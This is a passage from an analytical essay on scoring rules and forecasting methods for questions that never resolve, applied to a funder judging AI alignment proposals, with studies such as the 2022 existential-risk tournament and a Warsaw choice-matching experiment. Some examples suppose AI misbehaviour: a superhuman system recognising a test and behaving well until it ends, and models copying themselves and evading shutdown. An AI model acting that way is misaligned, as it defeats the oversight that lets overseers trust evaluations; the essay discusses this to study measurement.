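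| Median result | Lottery | Prize for matching the panel | Prize for matching the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of central forecasts | −0.34 | −0.52 | −0.53 |
| Error across the whole range of forecasts | −0.32 | −0.51 | −0.61 |
| Minutes spent | 37.1 | 43.8 | 41.5 |

Errors are measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so a more negative number means a more accurate forecast. On central forecasts, the researchers' main measure, both groups offered prizes for accuracy did better than the lottery group, and the difference between those two groups could easily have been chance. When participants had to give a full range, from a value they were 95% sure the answer would exceed to one they were 95% sure it would not, those scored against outcomes did somewhat better than those scored against the panel (p = 0.03).

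This is the best experimental support for the general idea, because the researchers could check the answers. But Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting the forecasts of a known elite rather than one another's. They might reasonably have treated those forecasts as a close substitute for the truth, so the trial resembles proxy scoring more than two equal groups scoring each other. The participants' simplest strategy was to work out the right answer. A skilled forecaster predicting an equally skilled group has more reason to think about that group's habits, and may be better at colluding with it. An alignment panel whose members are about equally expert would be in that harder position.

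Karger and colleagues tried the two-group version on questions nobody could check. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters each spent two weeks predicting how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under 13 policies or bundles of policies. Ordinary conditional forecasts are misleading here because a forecaster may expect a mask mandate mainly if the epidemic gets worse, and so predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if she thinks masks save lives. Since the questions didn't have to resolve, the organisers could ask what would happen if the government imposed each policy immediately and nothing else changed at first. A laboratory that wants to know how much a safety measure would reduce risk needs to ask the same kind of question, since the developers that adopt the measure may be the ones with the most dangerous systems.

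The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for their effects on deaths in 2020. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that the method gives stable answers. It's weaker evidence that the answers are right. For example, the forecasts of total deaths were too low. Across both teams, the median forecast was about 280,000 deaths for 2020 and 110,000 for 2021. Actual deaths were just under 379,000 in 2020 and had already reached 317,000 in 2021 by the end of September.

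A ranking of policies can be right even if the total is wrong, and some later research matched the teams' judgments, for example that banning gatherings of more than 50 people did relatively little. But several later studies found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, and the teams had ranked these as the most effective single policy. Karger and colleagues note that the stay-at-home order in their question was stricter than most American ones.

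In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated the average gap between their reports and their beliefs at about 15%. So more than a third sometimes predicted the other team's forecasts instead of the course of the pandemic, even though they had been chosen for their forecasting records.

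### Markets that settle on their last forecast

In both of these methods, the judges may never learn what Ana knows. Srinivasan and colleagues fix this by having people forecast in sequence, so that the judge sees every earlier number. Their self-resolving market works like this:

1. The funder announces a starting probability.
2. Experts arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and state their own.
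3. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
4. When it closes, the last few experts receive a flat fee.
5. Everyone else earns an amount that depends on how much she improved on the forecast before hers, with the very last forecast in place of the truth.

The measure of improvement is cross-entropy, the average logarithmic penalty that a forecast would receive if the event happened with the probability in the last forecast. If an expert moves the forecast from $q_0$ to $q_1$ and the last forecast is $r$, she earns

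$$r\ln\frac{q_1}{q_0}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

Suppose the market starts at 10% and Ana, who likes the proposal, moves it to 22.9%. At 100 dollars a point, she gains about 43 dollars if the market closes at 60% and loses about 11 dollars if it closes at 5%.

The flat fee removes an incentive to mislead the next expert. Cross-entropy scoring pays most when two forecasts agree and are both confident. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, a market starts at 50%, the first expert's evidence will lead her to either 49% or 99%, and the second expert knows almost nothing. If the first expert believes 49% and reports it, the second stays near 49% and the first's penalty is 0.69. If she reports 99% instead, the second believes her and reports about 99%, and the first's penalty falls to about 0.05.

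A lie like that works because the second expert has no evidence of his own. If enough experts with independent evidence come after the first expert, their information outweighs her lie, and her best strategy is to report what she believes. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many are enough. For reviewers as accurate as Ana and Ben, it gives 12. If reviewers found sound proposals promising 50% of the time instead of 80%, it would give 87. A funder who wants to score 30 people on average would need about 42 reviewers in the first case and 117 in the second. The formula is conservative, so fewer might be enough, but the number needed grows quickly as the question gets harder to judge.

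Because the closing time is random, experts can't know whether they will get the flat fee. An expert who knew they would get it would have no reason to make an effort.

Under five assumptions, honest forecasting by everyone is an equilibrium, in which each expert also believes that the earlier forecasts were honest:

- Experts are rational and indifferent to risk, and everyone knows this.
- They share a prior.
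- Different evidence always leads to different probabilities, so that each expert can work out from a forecast what evidence lay behind it.
- Experts' evidence is conditionally independent.
- Every expert has at least a minimum amount of information, and no piece of evidence is decisive.

Most of these assumptions are also standard for ordinary prediction markets. For alignment researchers, the third is about as doubtful as the common prior. If a researcher moves the forecast from 40% to 5%, her colleagues can't tell whether she has found a flaw or has always been a pessimist.

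### A bubble, or a forecast of the best-informed person

Copying is also an equilibrium if everyone expects later experts to copy the current number. Only the first expert then earns anything, and she earns more the further she moves the forecast. In a market that starts at 50%, she could say 99%, and if everyone repeated it she would collect about 64 dollars at 100 dollars a point.

Lehmann makes a similar criticism of a closely related market, proposed by Ahlstrom-Vij in 2020, in which trading stops at a random time and an asset is worth its price at that moment. He calls it a "bubble without a fundamental value". The price depends only on what people think the price will be, whereas a share in an ordinary prediction market pays out if an event happens.

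Srinivasan and colleagues reply that the last expert has seen every earlier forecast, and so knows more than anyone before her. If all the experts used their own evidence, her forecast reflects it, and people who try to predict her are in effect predicting the truth. This shows that the final forecast would be worth predicting if experts were honest, but not that they will be, because each expert's honesty depends on expecting honesty from those who come later. The last expert may also have seen many forecasts but little evidence, if the earlier experts all read the same two posts.

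The criticism is much weaker if the last participants in the market have some other reason to get the answer right. Srinivasan and colleagues mention that an organiser could make trusted experts the last participants. The funder could pay these experts to study the proposal in depth, so that the market forecasts the result of a careful review. But the funder would need enough experts to outweigh any attempt to mislead them.

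Experiments have not settled the matter. Ahlstrom-Vij had online participants trade play money on the share of black balls in an urn, and found his market as accurate as an ordinary one. Lehmann notes that very few participants passed the comprehension check, so they may not have realised the two markets were different. Slamka and colleagues (2012) tested three markets that settled on their own prices, with 78 people, and found all three slightly less accurate than an ordinary market. On yes-or-no questions, none of the three beat chance, so participants may have had little knowledge for any market to collect. Neither study tested the design with cross-entropy payments and flat fees. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves call empirical tests the most important next step.

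### Choosing between rival experts

All three methods reward experts for predicting what a particular set of people will say, so the funder's choice of those people can decide the answer. Suppose a reference group has eleven members. Six belong to a school that gives an oversight method a 60% chance of working, and five belong to one that gives it 5%. The median is 60%, but if the funder replaces one optimist with a pessimist, the median drops to 5%. The mean moves only from 35% to 30%, but neither school believes either figure. An expert who understands the scheme will therefore spend her time finding out who is in the group.

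Karger and colleagues prefer superforecasters as judges, partly because outsiders can't easily guess their political leanings, so anyone trying to predict their answers mostly has to think about the question. Superforecasters' track records also make people less inclined to assume that they are biased. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes using reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios, the quality of explanations and ways to reduce risk. A large tournament on existential risk has since used the method.

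On technical alignment questions, though, superforecasters may know less than the people they are supposed to judge. If the funder scores specialists against the superforecasters' judgments, the specialists do best by reporting what a sensible outsider would conclude, which the funder could have learned more cheaply by asking outsiders. Specialists know the subject, but no record shows that their judgments about superhuman systems are accurate. The funder could let superforecasters read the specialists' arguments before forecasting, but the superforecasters might then just favour the better writers.

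Another approach is to predict each school's views separately. Karger and colleagues describe work by Scoblic and colleagues (2021), who identified four schools of thought on China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each school would say. This assumes that every school has part of the truth. A funder could similarly pay Ana for predicting the optimists' median and, separately, the pessimists' median. That would reward her for understanding both groups and show the funder which narrower questions they disagree on. It wouldn't show which group is right or give Ana a reason to reveal her own view.

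### Knowledge that the judges lack

Suppose again that Ana finds a flaw that lowers her probability for the proposal to 5%. She thinks the reference group has a one-in-four chance of finding it too and saying 5%, and that otherwise it will say 40%. Under a quadratic rule, her best report is the probability-weighted average of those two answers, about 31%. The funder would think she was mildly sceptical and would not know that she had found a serious problem. Reporting her honest 5% instead would cost her about 7 dollars on average, on a 100-dollar scale.

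Karger and colleagues answer this worry with a calculation. If each person on a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that the whole team misses it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster should assume that the other team knows it. This conclusion depends on both numbers. The chance of missing the fact rises to 43% with eight people, and to 61% with 50 people who each have a 1% chance of discovering it. The chances also aren't independent if everyone has the same training and the flaw lies outside it. One person's discovery moves the median only if she persuades her teammates.

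In a self-resolving market, the judge will at least see Ana's forecast. But an unexplained 5% may look like an outlier after several forecasts near 40%, so the funder would need to publish her reasons with it. If her reasons persuade later experts, she will earn more than anyone who repeated the 40%, whether or not the flaw is real.

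## Near-term accuracy as evidence about distant questions

A funder who doubts that any panel's verdict can stand in for the truth might look at people's records instead. Some questions about AI do resolve, so he could find out who answers those well and give the same people more say on the questions that don't. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Some people are more accurate than others on questions that resolve.
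2. Their skill carries over to longer horizons and other subjects.
3. Their forecasts on distant questions therefore deserve more weight.

Superforecasters' records are the best evidence for the first step. The other two steps are much harder to test. The largest attempt began in 2022, and most of its questions are still unresolved.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. About half were superforecasters and the rest were mostly experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar subjects. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with others from their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another mixed team's arguments. For questions that wouldn't resolve in time, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. They also paid for written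 arguments that persuaded others.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

The two groups disagreed most about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion didn't materially move either side. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, some participants blamed the format. They had argued in slow comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject in the meantime.

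Both medians are imperfect measures of what their groups think. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Answers to questions about tiny probabilities can also depend heavily on the wording. In a parallel survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds, with different examples to guide them. Participants in the tournament were probably less suggestible, but the organisers didn't test that.

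### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though it didn't beat the trend rule either.

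AI was the subject on which the groups differed most clearly. Both underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by more.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
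| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A funder can use this table to judge roughly whom to trust about AI progress by dividing the experts' probability on each question by the superforecasters'. The four ratios multiply to about 65, so if the results were independent, a funder who began with equal trust in the two groups should now favour the experts by 65 to 1. But the results are far from independent, because all four reflect language models improving faster than almost anyone expected. Counting them as a single observation gives a ratio closer to 3 to 1.

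That is a reason to prefer the experts on how fast AI will improve, but the funder also wants to know how dangerous it will be. When asked to suppose that AI as capable as humans, or comparably transformative, arrives by 2070, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk from AI, to about 1%. So even superforecasters who came to agree with the experts about speed would have stayed well below the experts' 3%.

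The experts may also have been right for a reason that doesn't generalise. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress rapidly. Specialists in climate technology also expected rapid progress, and they were wrong by more than the superforecasters. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50.

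The institute also compared participants' near-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero, meaning that accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones. With only 38 resolved questions, chance could easily hide a real connection. But if the result is right, the third step has little practical use here, even if sound, because giving more weight to accurate forecasters would barely change the estimate of risk.

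Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. A funder who selected people for that skill would get lower risk estimates than one who selected them by their record on real outcomes.

### Longer horizons and smaller probabilities

Very few studies have run long enough to test whether forecasting skill extends to forecasts decades ahead. Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on border changes, where expertise gave no advantage at short range.

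This gives the second step some support. If specialists have an advantage in forecasting a subject over five years, it's reasonable to expect them to keep some of it over twenty-five. But the researchers chose things that change slowly, and forecasters had decades of history to learn from. AI has changed quickly, and there is no history of superhuman systems.

Forecasts of small probabilities are also hard to tell apart. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a set of independent events a 0.38% chance, another gives each a 3% chance, and none happens. Each non-event favours the first forecaster by a factor of only 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.027, so it would take 113 of them to favour her by 20 to 1. The tournament had too few resolved questions to settle such a difference, and most of them concerned something else.

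They also rewarded people for expecting little to happen. The institute notes that the mechanical rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who always predicts little change will have an excellent record until something unprecedented happens, which is what the funder is asking about.

A forecaster with a good record may no longer hold the views that earned it. The tournament closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures for AI risk are four years old. Specialists have since shifted their forecasts by years at a time. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before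 the update, the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of such AI arriving before 2029. The same month, Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, so large revisions aren't a sign of bad forecasting. These revisions also make the forecasts easier to score, because a forecast of 2027 will prove right or wrong quite soon, and a funder can apply an ordinary scoring rule to it. The funder will then know whose timelines were accurate, but still won't know whose safety proposals would work.

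### Looking for a question that would change minds

The tournament may have asked the wrong near-term questions, and the institute ran a follow-up to look for better ones. Ezra Karger, its research director, described the project in Rodriguez and Harris's interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The institute recruited 22 people from the two extremes of opinion. By Karger's account, the concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptical group at 0.1%. The participants each spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the two groups closer together.

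Learning the answer to the best question they found would narrow the 25-point gap by about one point on average. Karger said this result saddened him most. He concluded that the disagreement came mainly from different long-run expectations and worldviews, such as views on how well institutions respond to danger.

One of the strongest questions was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. If it doesn't happen, then to be consistent, they should lower their estimate only to about 0.09%. So the answer they expect would barely change their estimate.

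An average of one point therefore means that each side expects the next few years to go roughly as it already thinks. A surprise could still change their views a great deal. The groups also agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. Much of their dispute is about when the danger arrives, since over the next thousand years the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30% and the concerned group at 40%, using a broader definition that included a collapse in population.

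### Forecasting the next forecast

A funder can tie a distant question to a nearer one by asking people today what forecasters will say about it in five years. Five years later, the funder asks a new panel the distant question, pays the first group according to how close their predictions came, and asks the new panel to predict the next panel's answer. This creates a chain of short-term questions leading to the distant one.

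The method relies on a rule of probability. If people in 2031 will know everything Ana knows now and more, and will reason well, then her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she thinks they might give:

$$P_{2026}(\text{event}) = E_{2026}\big[P_{2031}(\text{event})\big]$$

Suppose Ana thinks there is a one-in-four chance that new evidence will lead the 2031 panel to say 65%, and that otherwise it will say 5%. The weighted average is 20%, so that should be her own probability, and a quadratic rule rewards her for reporting it. But if she thinks the panel will be predictably wrong, the rule rewards her for forecasting the panel's mistaken answer instead of reporting her own probability, as it would with any biased proxy.

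Such mistakes also distort the forecasts of earlier panels. If everyone expects the 2036 panel to be ten points too pessimistic, the 2031 panel should add ten points to its own forecast, and so should today's. An eventual outcome would give the last panel a reason to forecast honestly, which would give the earlier panels a reason to do the same. If the question never resolves, the chain has the same weakness as a market that settles on its own last price, and people may end up forecasting a convention.

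Forecasters can be paid for a prediction about extinction only if they survive. Suppose Ana puts the total risk by 2100 at 20%, including 5 percentage points before 2031. A panel that meets in 2031 will know that extinction didn't happen before then, so if it otherwise agrees with her, it will put the risk at 15/95, or about 16%. Ana will be paid only if that panel meets, so she has an incentive to report 16% instead of 20%. The distortion is larger for anyone who thinks the danger is close, as more forecasters now do.

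Still, a chain seems useful for a question on which evidence will accumulate and a later panel will clearly know more. For example, a funder who had offered to pay for accurate predictions a year before the timeline revisions of late 2026 would have rewarded anyone who foresaw them, without waiting for superhuman AI.

### Choice-matching

Another method uses a near-term question whose answer can be checked. In *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019) proposed scoring each person partly on her own performance in a second task and partly on the performance of those who gave the same answer as she did to the question that can't be checked. In their main version, the second task is to predict how everyone else will answer. They show that other tasks can work too, and Lehmann gives the example of a near-term forecast, in which people who estimate how much of the world's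 energy will come from fusion in 2100 also forecast whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030.

For a funder, the procedure would be:

1. Each expert answers the distant question by choosing from a short list.
2. Each also forecasts a related question that will resolve soon.
3. When it resolves, the funder scores everyone's forecast with a proper rule.
4. He pays each expert a weighted average of her own score and the average score of the others who chose her answer to the distant question.

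Write $S_{\text{own}}$ for her own score, $\bar S_{\text{group}}$ for the others' average and $\lambda$ for a weight between 0 and 1 that the funder chooses. Her payment is

$$\lambda\, S_{\text{own}} + (1-\lambda)\, \bar S_{\text{group}}$$

An expert gets nothing unless every possible answer was chosen by at least one other panel member. This stops a panel from collecting payments by all giving the same answer.

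Suppose the distant question is whether a monitoring protocol would still work on a superhuman system. Believers think it would, and doubters think it would fail. The near question is whether the protocol will catch nine in ten planted attacks in next year's test. Believers give that an 80% chance, and doubters, including Ana, give it 50%. Under the 100-dollar quadratic payment from earlier examples, Ana expects the doubters' forecasts to earn 75 dollars and the believers' to earn 66. With $\lambda$ at one half, she expects to earn 4.50 dollars more by stating her real view than by joining the believers. A believer expects 84 dollars from his own group's forecasts and 75 from the doubters', so he also expects to earn 4.50 dollars more by being honest.

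The funder doesn't need to know anyone's prior, and the payment is easier to explain than the truth serum's. But, as in peer prediction, the incentive to be honest shrinks with the square of the gap between forecasts, in this case the two groups' near-term forecasts. If the groups said 75% and 70% instead of 80% and 50%, an expert would gain about 12 cents by being honest.

Near-term accuracy is seriously limited as evidence about AI risk, because people who disagree about the distant future often make similar predictions for the next few years. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament compared the participants most and least worried about AI, they found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators. A funder who paid experts for accuracy on most of those indicators would give them almost no incentive to be honest about extinction.

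The proof also assumes that people who share an answer share a forecast. Cvitanić and colleagues show that forecasts need only be closer within groups than between them. They also warn that someone may claim to belong to whichever group she expects to forecast best. In their example, a person asked about her occupation might pretend to be a labour economist, because economists know how common each occupation is. Similarly, a reviewer who thinks the doubters include the people who built next year's test has a reason to call herself a doubter.

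### The Warsaw study

In *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026) tried the method on a question about preferences. In early 2021 they asked about 200 people in Warsaw how much extra tax they would pay each year for solar panels in the city's public spaces. The programme was hypothetical, so nobody could check the answers. Each participant also decided how to split 1,000 zloty (about 220 euros at the time) between themselves and a foundation that plants forests. The researchers carried out the split for a few participants chosen at random.

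In the choice-matching group, participants learned that for some of those chosen, the donation would be the average donation of people who had named a similar amount for solar panels. Someone who cared little for the environment but claimed to value solar panels highly might therefore be grouped with generous donors and give away more than she wanted.

That reasoning works only if people expect those who would pay more for solar panels to give more to forests. In a separate survey of 166 people from the same panel, only 50 to 54% expected this, depending on how much of the procedure the researchers explained. Between 25 and 29% expected the opposite, and the rest expected no connection. If participants in the main study thought the same way, the payment gave about half of them either no reason to be honest or a reason to lie. The actual connection was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.145.

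People in the choice-matching group said they would pay 300 zloty on average, compared with 198 in the control group. Zawojska and Krawczyk argue that this probably reflects greater honesty, since people answering an open question about a tax may understate what they would pay to keep the tax low. Nobody knows the true values, though, so the higher figure could be an exaggeration. Fewer people in the choice-matching group said they "definitely" understood the instructions (58% against 81%).

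Lehmann thinks the required link does not hold and points out another loophole. A keen environmentalist could claim to care little about solar panels so that she is grouped with the low donors, then raise their average by pledging a large sum to the forest. If the researchers then gave her money to keep, she could donate that as well. An alignment researcher who wants to influence a funder's decision might look for similar loopholes.

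### When the near question misleads

The monitoring example can fail in the same way. Suppose Ana thinks the protocol has an 80% chance of passing next year's test but would fail on a superhuman system, which would recognise a test and behave well until it was over. The other doubters say 50% because they think the protocol is bad at catching attacks. Ana now expects 84 dollars from the believers' forecasts and 75 from the doubters', so honesty about the distant question costs her 4.50 dollars. The funder has penalised the objection he most needs to hear, that the test doesn't measure what he cares about.

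Paying Ana only for her forecast of the test would avoid this penalty but wouldn't reveal her objection. If Ben believes in the protocol and also forecasts 80%, he and Ana will earn identical scores whatever the result. The funder can't learn which of them is right about superhuman systems from tests on which their forecasts agree, however many it runs.

The result of the test could also mislead him directly. Suppose 1 protocol in 10 would work on a superhuman system, and that 90% of those pass the test, along with 60% of the others. After a pass, the probability that the protocol would work is

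$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.6}\approx 14\%$$

A failure would lower the probability that a protocol is sound to about 3%, so the test is better at ruling protocols out than at confirming them. The 60% probability after a pass may also fall, because developers will tune their protocols to the kinds of attack in the test once money depends on it. If unsound protocols come to pass 90% of the time, as sound ones do, a pass carries no information about soundness, even though more protocols pass than before.

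A more useful near-term question would be one on which Ana and Ben disagree. The funder could ask how the detection rate will change as the monitored model becomes more capable relative to the monitor. Ana might expect it to fall from 90% to 50% over the next two generations of models, while Ben expects it to stay near 90%. The funder should ask them what they expect before choosing the question, much as Zawojska and Krawczyk recommend checking the assumed link before the main study. A steep fall would be strong evidence against the protocol, but a steady rate would be weaker evidence for it, because Ana could reasonably reply that none of the models tested so far was capable enough to recognise the test.

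## Careful review of a random sample

A funder who can't find a near-term question to stand in for the distant one can use spot checks instead. He asks someone he trusts to spend a week evaluating a proposal that reviewers judged in an afternoon, then scores the reviewers against that verdict. He can't do this for forty proposals, but he may be able to do it for four. If he picks the four at random after the reviewers have reported, they have to treat every proposal as one that might be checked.

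### Fewer checks, larger payments

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 70% chance that the evaluator will approve a proposal. If the funder evaluates every proposal and uses the 100-dollar quadratic payment from earlier, she expects $79 for saying 70% and $75 for saying 90%. If he checks one proposal in ten and pays ten times as much for those, she expects a tenth of $790 or a tenth of $750, which are the same two amounts. For any chance $c$ of a check and any score $S$,

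$$c \times \frac{S}{c} = S$$

Lehmann gives the example of asking people whether ten studies will replicate. This can reward honesty even if researchers repeat only one of the studies.

The averages are the same, but the risk differs. The funder can reduce the risk by paying the 100 dollars every time and multiplying only the penalty by ten.

| If Ana honestly says 70% | Every proposal checked | 1 in 10 checked, whole payment times ten | 1 in 10 checked, $100 minus ten times the penalty |
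|---|---|---|---|
| Expected pay | $79 | $79 | $79 |
| Advantage over saying 90% | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Standard deviation | $18 | $244 | $86 |
| Worst result | $51 | $0 | −$390 |

In the last column, Ana may owe the funder money, which few reviewers would accept. Judging many proposals also reduces the risk. If she judges forty independent proposals, the standard deviation of her average pay per proposal in the middle column falls from $244 to about $39.

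A reviewer who dislikes risk will still be tempted to shade her answers towards 50%. At ten times the normal payment, an honest answer of 70% earns Ana $910 if the evaluator approves the proposal and $510 if not, whereas 50% earns her $750 either way. Answering 50% costs her only $4 on average, because the funder probably won't check the proposal.

Ana also has to believe that the checks will happen. Once the funder has the reports, he may be tempted to skip the checks, since each one takes a week of an expert's time. If Ana suspects that the real chance of a check is 2% rather than the promised 10%, she expects to gain only a fifth as much from being honest and reading carefully. The funder could make his promise more believable by paying the evaluator in advance.

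The funder will also want to check the proposals he is about to fund, since mistakes about those cost him most. But if he deducts penalties only for proposals that reviewers liked, Ana can always keep her full 100 dollars by saying she dislikes every proposal. He can check favoured proposals more often than others, as long as every proposal has some chance of being checked and he divides each score by the probability that its proposal would be checked.

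### Why peer payments can require more checks

The funder still has to decide what to pay reviewers for the proposals he doesn't check. He could pay a flat fee, or he could score reviewers against one another. Gao and colleagues proved that peer scoring can require him to check more than a flat fee would when reviewers can coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to observe, such as whether a proposal includes an experiment. This can happen even though peer scores use information that a flat fee ignores.

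With a flat fee, the calculation involves only one reviewer. Let $k$ be the cost of a careful reading, and let $D$ be how much more a careful report earns than the best report she could give without reading, if the funder checks. Reading is worthwhile once the chance of a check reaches

$$p=\frac{k}{D}$$

Above that threshold, careful, honest reporting is best for her whatever her colleagues do, because the formula doesn't depend on their behavior. No scheme based on reports alone could guarantee this for a single question.

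Suppose the funder uses the subtraction rule from earlier but compares Ana with an evaluator who is always right. The rule pays for agreement on the same proposal and deducts agreement on different ones. In the 1-in-10 example, she earns 0.09 points by reading carefully and nothing by looking for an experiment. If a point is worth $55,600, a careful report on a checked proposal earns about $5,000. Reading costs her $500, so the funder needs to check 10% of proposals to cover that cost.

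Now suppose he replaces the flat fee with peer scores at the same rate per point. On unchecked proposals, reviewers who all read carefully earn 0.045 points each, or about $2,500. Reviewers who all look for an experiment earn 0.5 points, or $27,800, and save themselves the reading. For careful reading to pay the panel better than skimming, the chance of a check must satisfy

$$5{,}000\,p+2{,}500\,(1-p)-500 \;\ge\; 27{,}800\,(1-p)$$

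which means checking about 85% of proposals instead of 10%. Lower peer payments bring the figure down towards 10%, but never below it. The checks now have to outweigh the profit from skimming together, which the funder himself created.

For this result, Gao and colleagues set a demanding standard, which is that honesty must be the most profitable equilibrium for everyone or the skimming equilibrium must disappear. If Ana already trusts her colleagues to read, peer payments of $2,500 cover her $500 of effort without any checks. A funder who is confident that his panel will settle on honesty can therefore use peer scores to save on checks. Otherwise, he should pay a flat fee.

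The proof also assumes that reviewers don't mind risk. In the basic model, the low-effort signal takes no effort at all, looks the same to everyone and is unrelated to quality. The funder is assumed to care how many checks are made but not how much he pays out, which fits a teacher awarding marks better than a foundation spending money. The theorem covers only schemes that can work with as few as three people and without knowing how their impressions are distributed, so it excludes the 2005 peer-prediction method and the original truth serum.

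*Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020), a later summary, allows the low-effort signal to be somewhat related to quality. It also answers the objection that a large class could never agree on which superficial feature to use. Students who each combine several features, such as length, spelling and vocabulary, may arrive at similar grades without agreeing on which features to use. The researchers had used spot checks with flat pay in a large university class for three years, and report that the system worked well.

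Gao and colleagues also describe a compromise by de Alfaro and others, who arrange graders in layers. Trusted evaluators check the top layer, and each layer's reports are used to check the layer below. Honesty is the only equilibrium if all graders know which layer they are in and the incentives at the top are strong enough. A funder could use this to check a large panel with only a few careful evaluations, but any prejudice at the top would spread to every layer.

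### When the evaluator is also guessing

All these results assume that the trusted evaluation is unbiased, though it may be noisy. A teaching assistant's marking of an essay is probably close to unbiased. But in alignment, the careful check is another judgment, made by someone with more time.

A small bias in the evaluator is enough to remove the incentive to read carefully. Suppose the evaluator approves 60% of proposals that include an experiment and 40% of those that don't. Under the subtraction rule, a reviewer who only looks for an experiment earns 0.10 points on a checked proposal, more than the 0.09 a careful reader would earn if the evaluator never made a mistake. Checking more proposals would then increase the reward for skimming.

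The evaluator should do things that reviewers can't do in an afternoon, such as rerunning the experiments, questioning the team and paying someone to try to break the proposal. This also helps an expert who is the only one to notice a fatal flaw, because an evaluator who has a week and the expert's written explanation has a fair chance of seeing it too.

### Forecasting one researcher's conclusions

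A 2019 experiment tested whether a group can predict what a trusted evaluator will conclude. As *Part 2 Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes, the evaluator was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the factual claims in books. She picked ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution, for example that Britain's legal climate favoured industry more than continental Europe's did. It then went as follows:

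1. Van Nostrand spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first estimate of how likely it was to be true, as a range of probabilities.
2. Forecasters predicted what she would say after about 45 minutes of research. Beyond a base fee, they earned more the further they beat the group's average forecast.
3. The organisers picked eight of the ten claims at random, and she spent six hours researching them.
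4. While working, she could see the forecasters' sources but not their opinions. Afterwards she saw everything and could change her answers, but didn't.

The organisers recruited the 19 forecasters mainly through effective altruism events and forecasting sites. Their average forecast did well, with a logarithmic score of about −0.5, roughly what someone gets for giving 70% to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates scored about −4, like giving 5% to an event that happens. A second group, made up of online workers, did about as badly as Van Nostrand. But these workers put in less effort and didn't know who would judge the claims, so we can't learn much about forecasting skill from the comparison.

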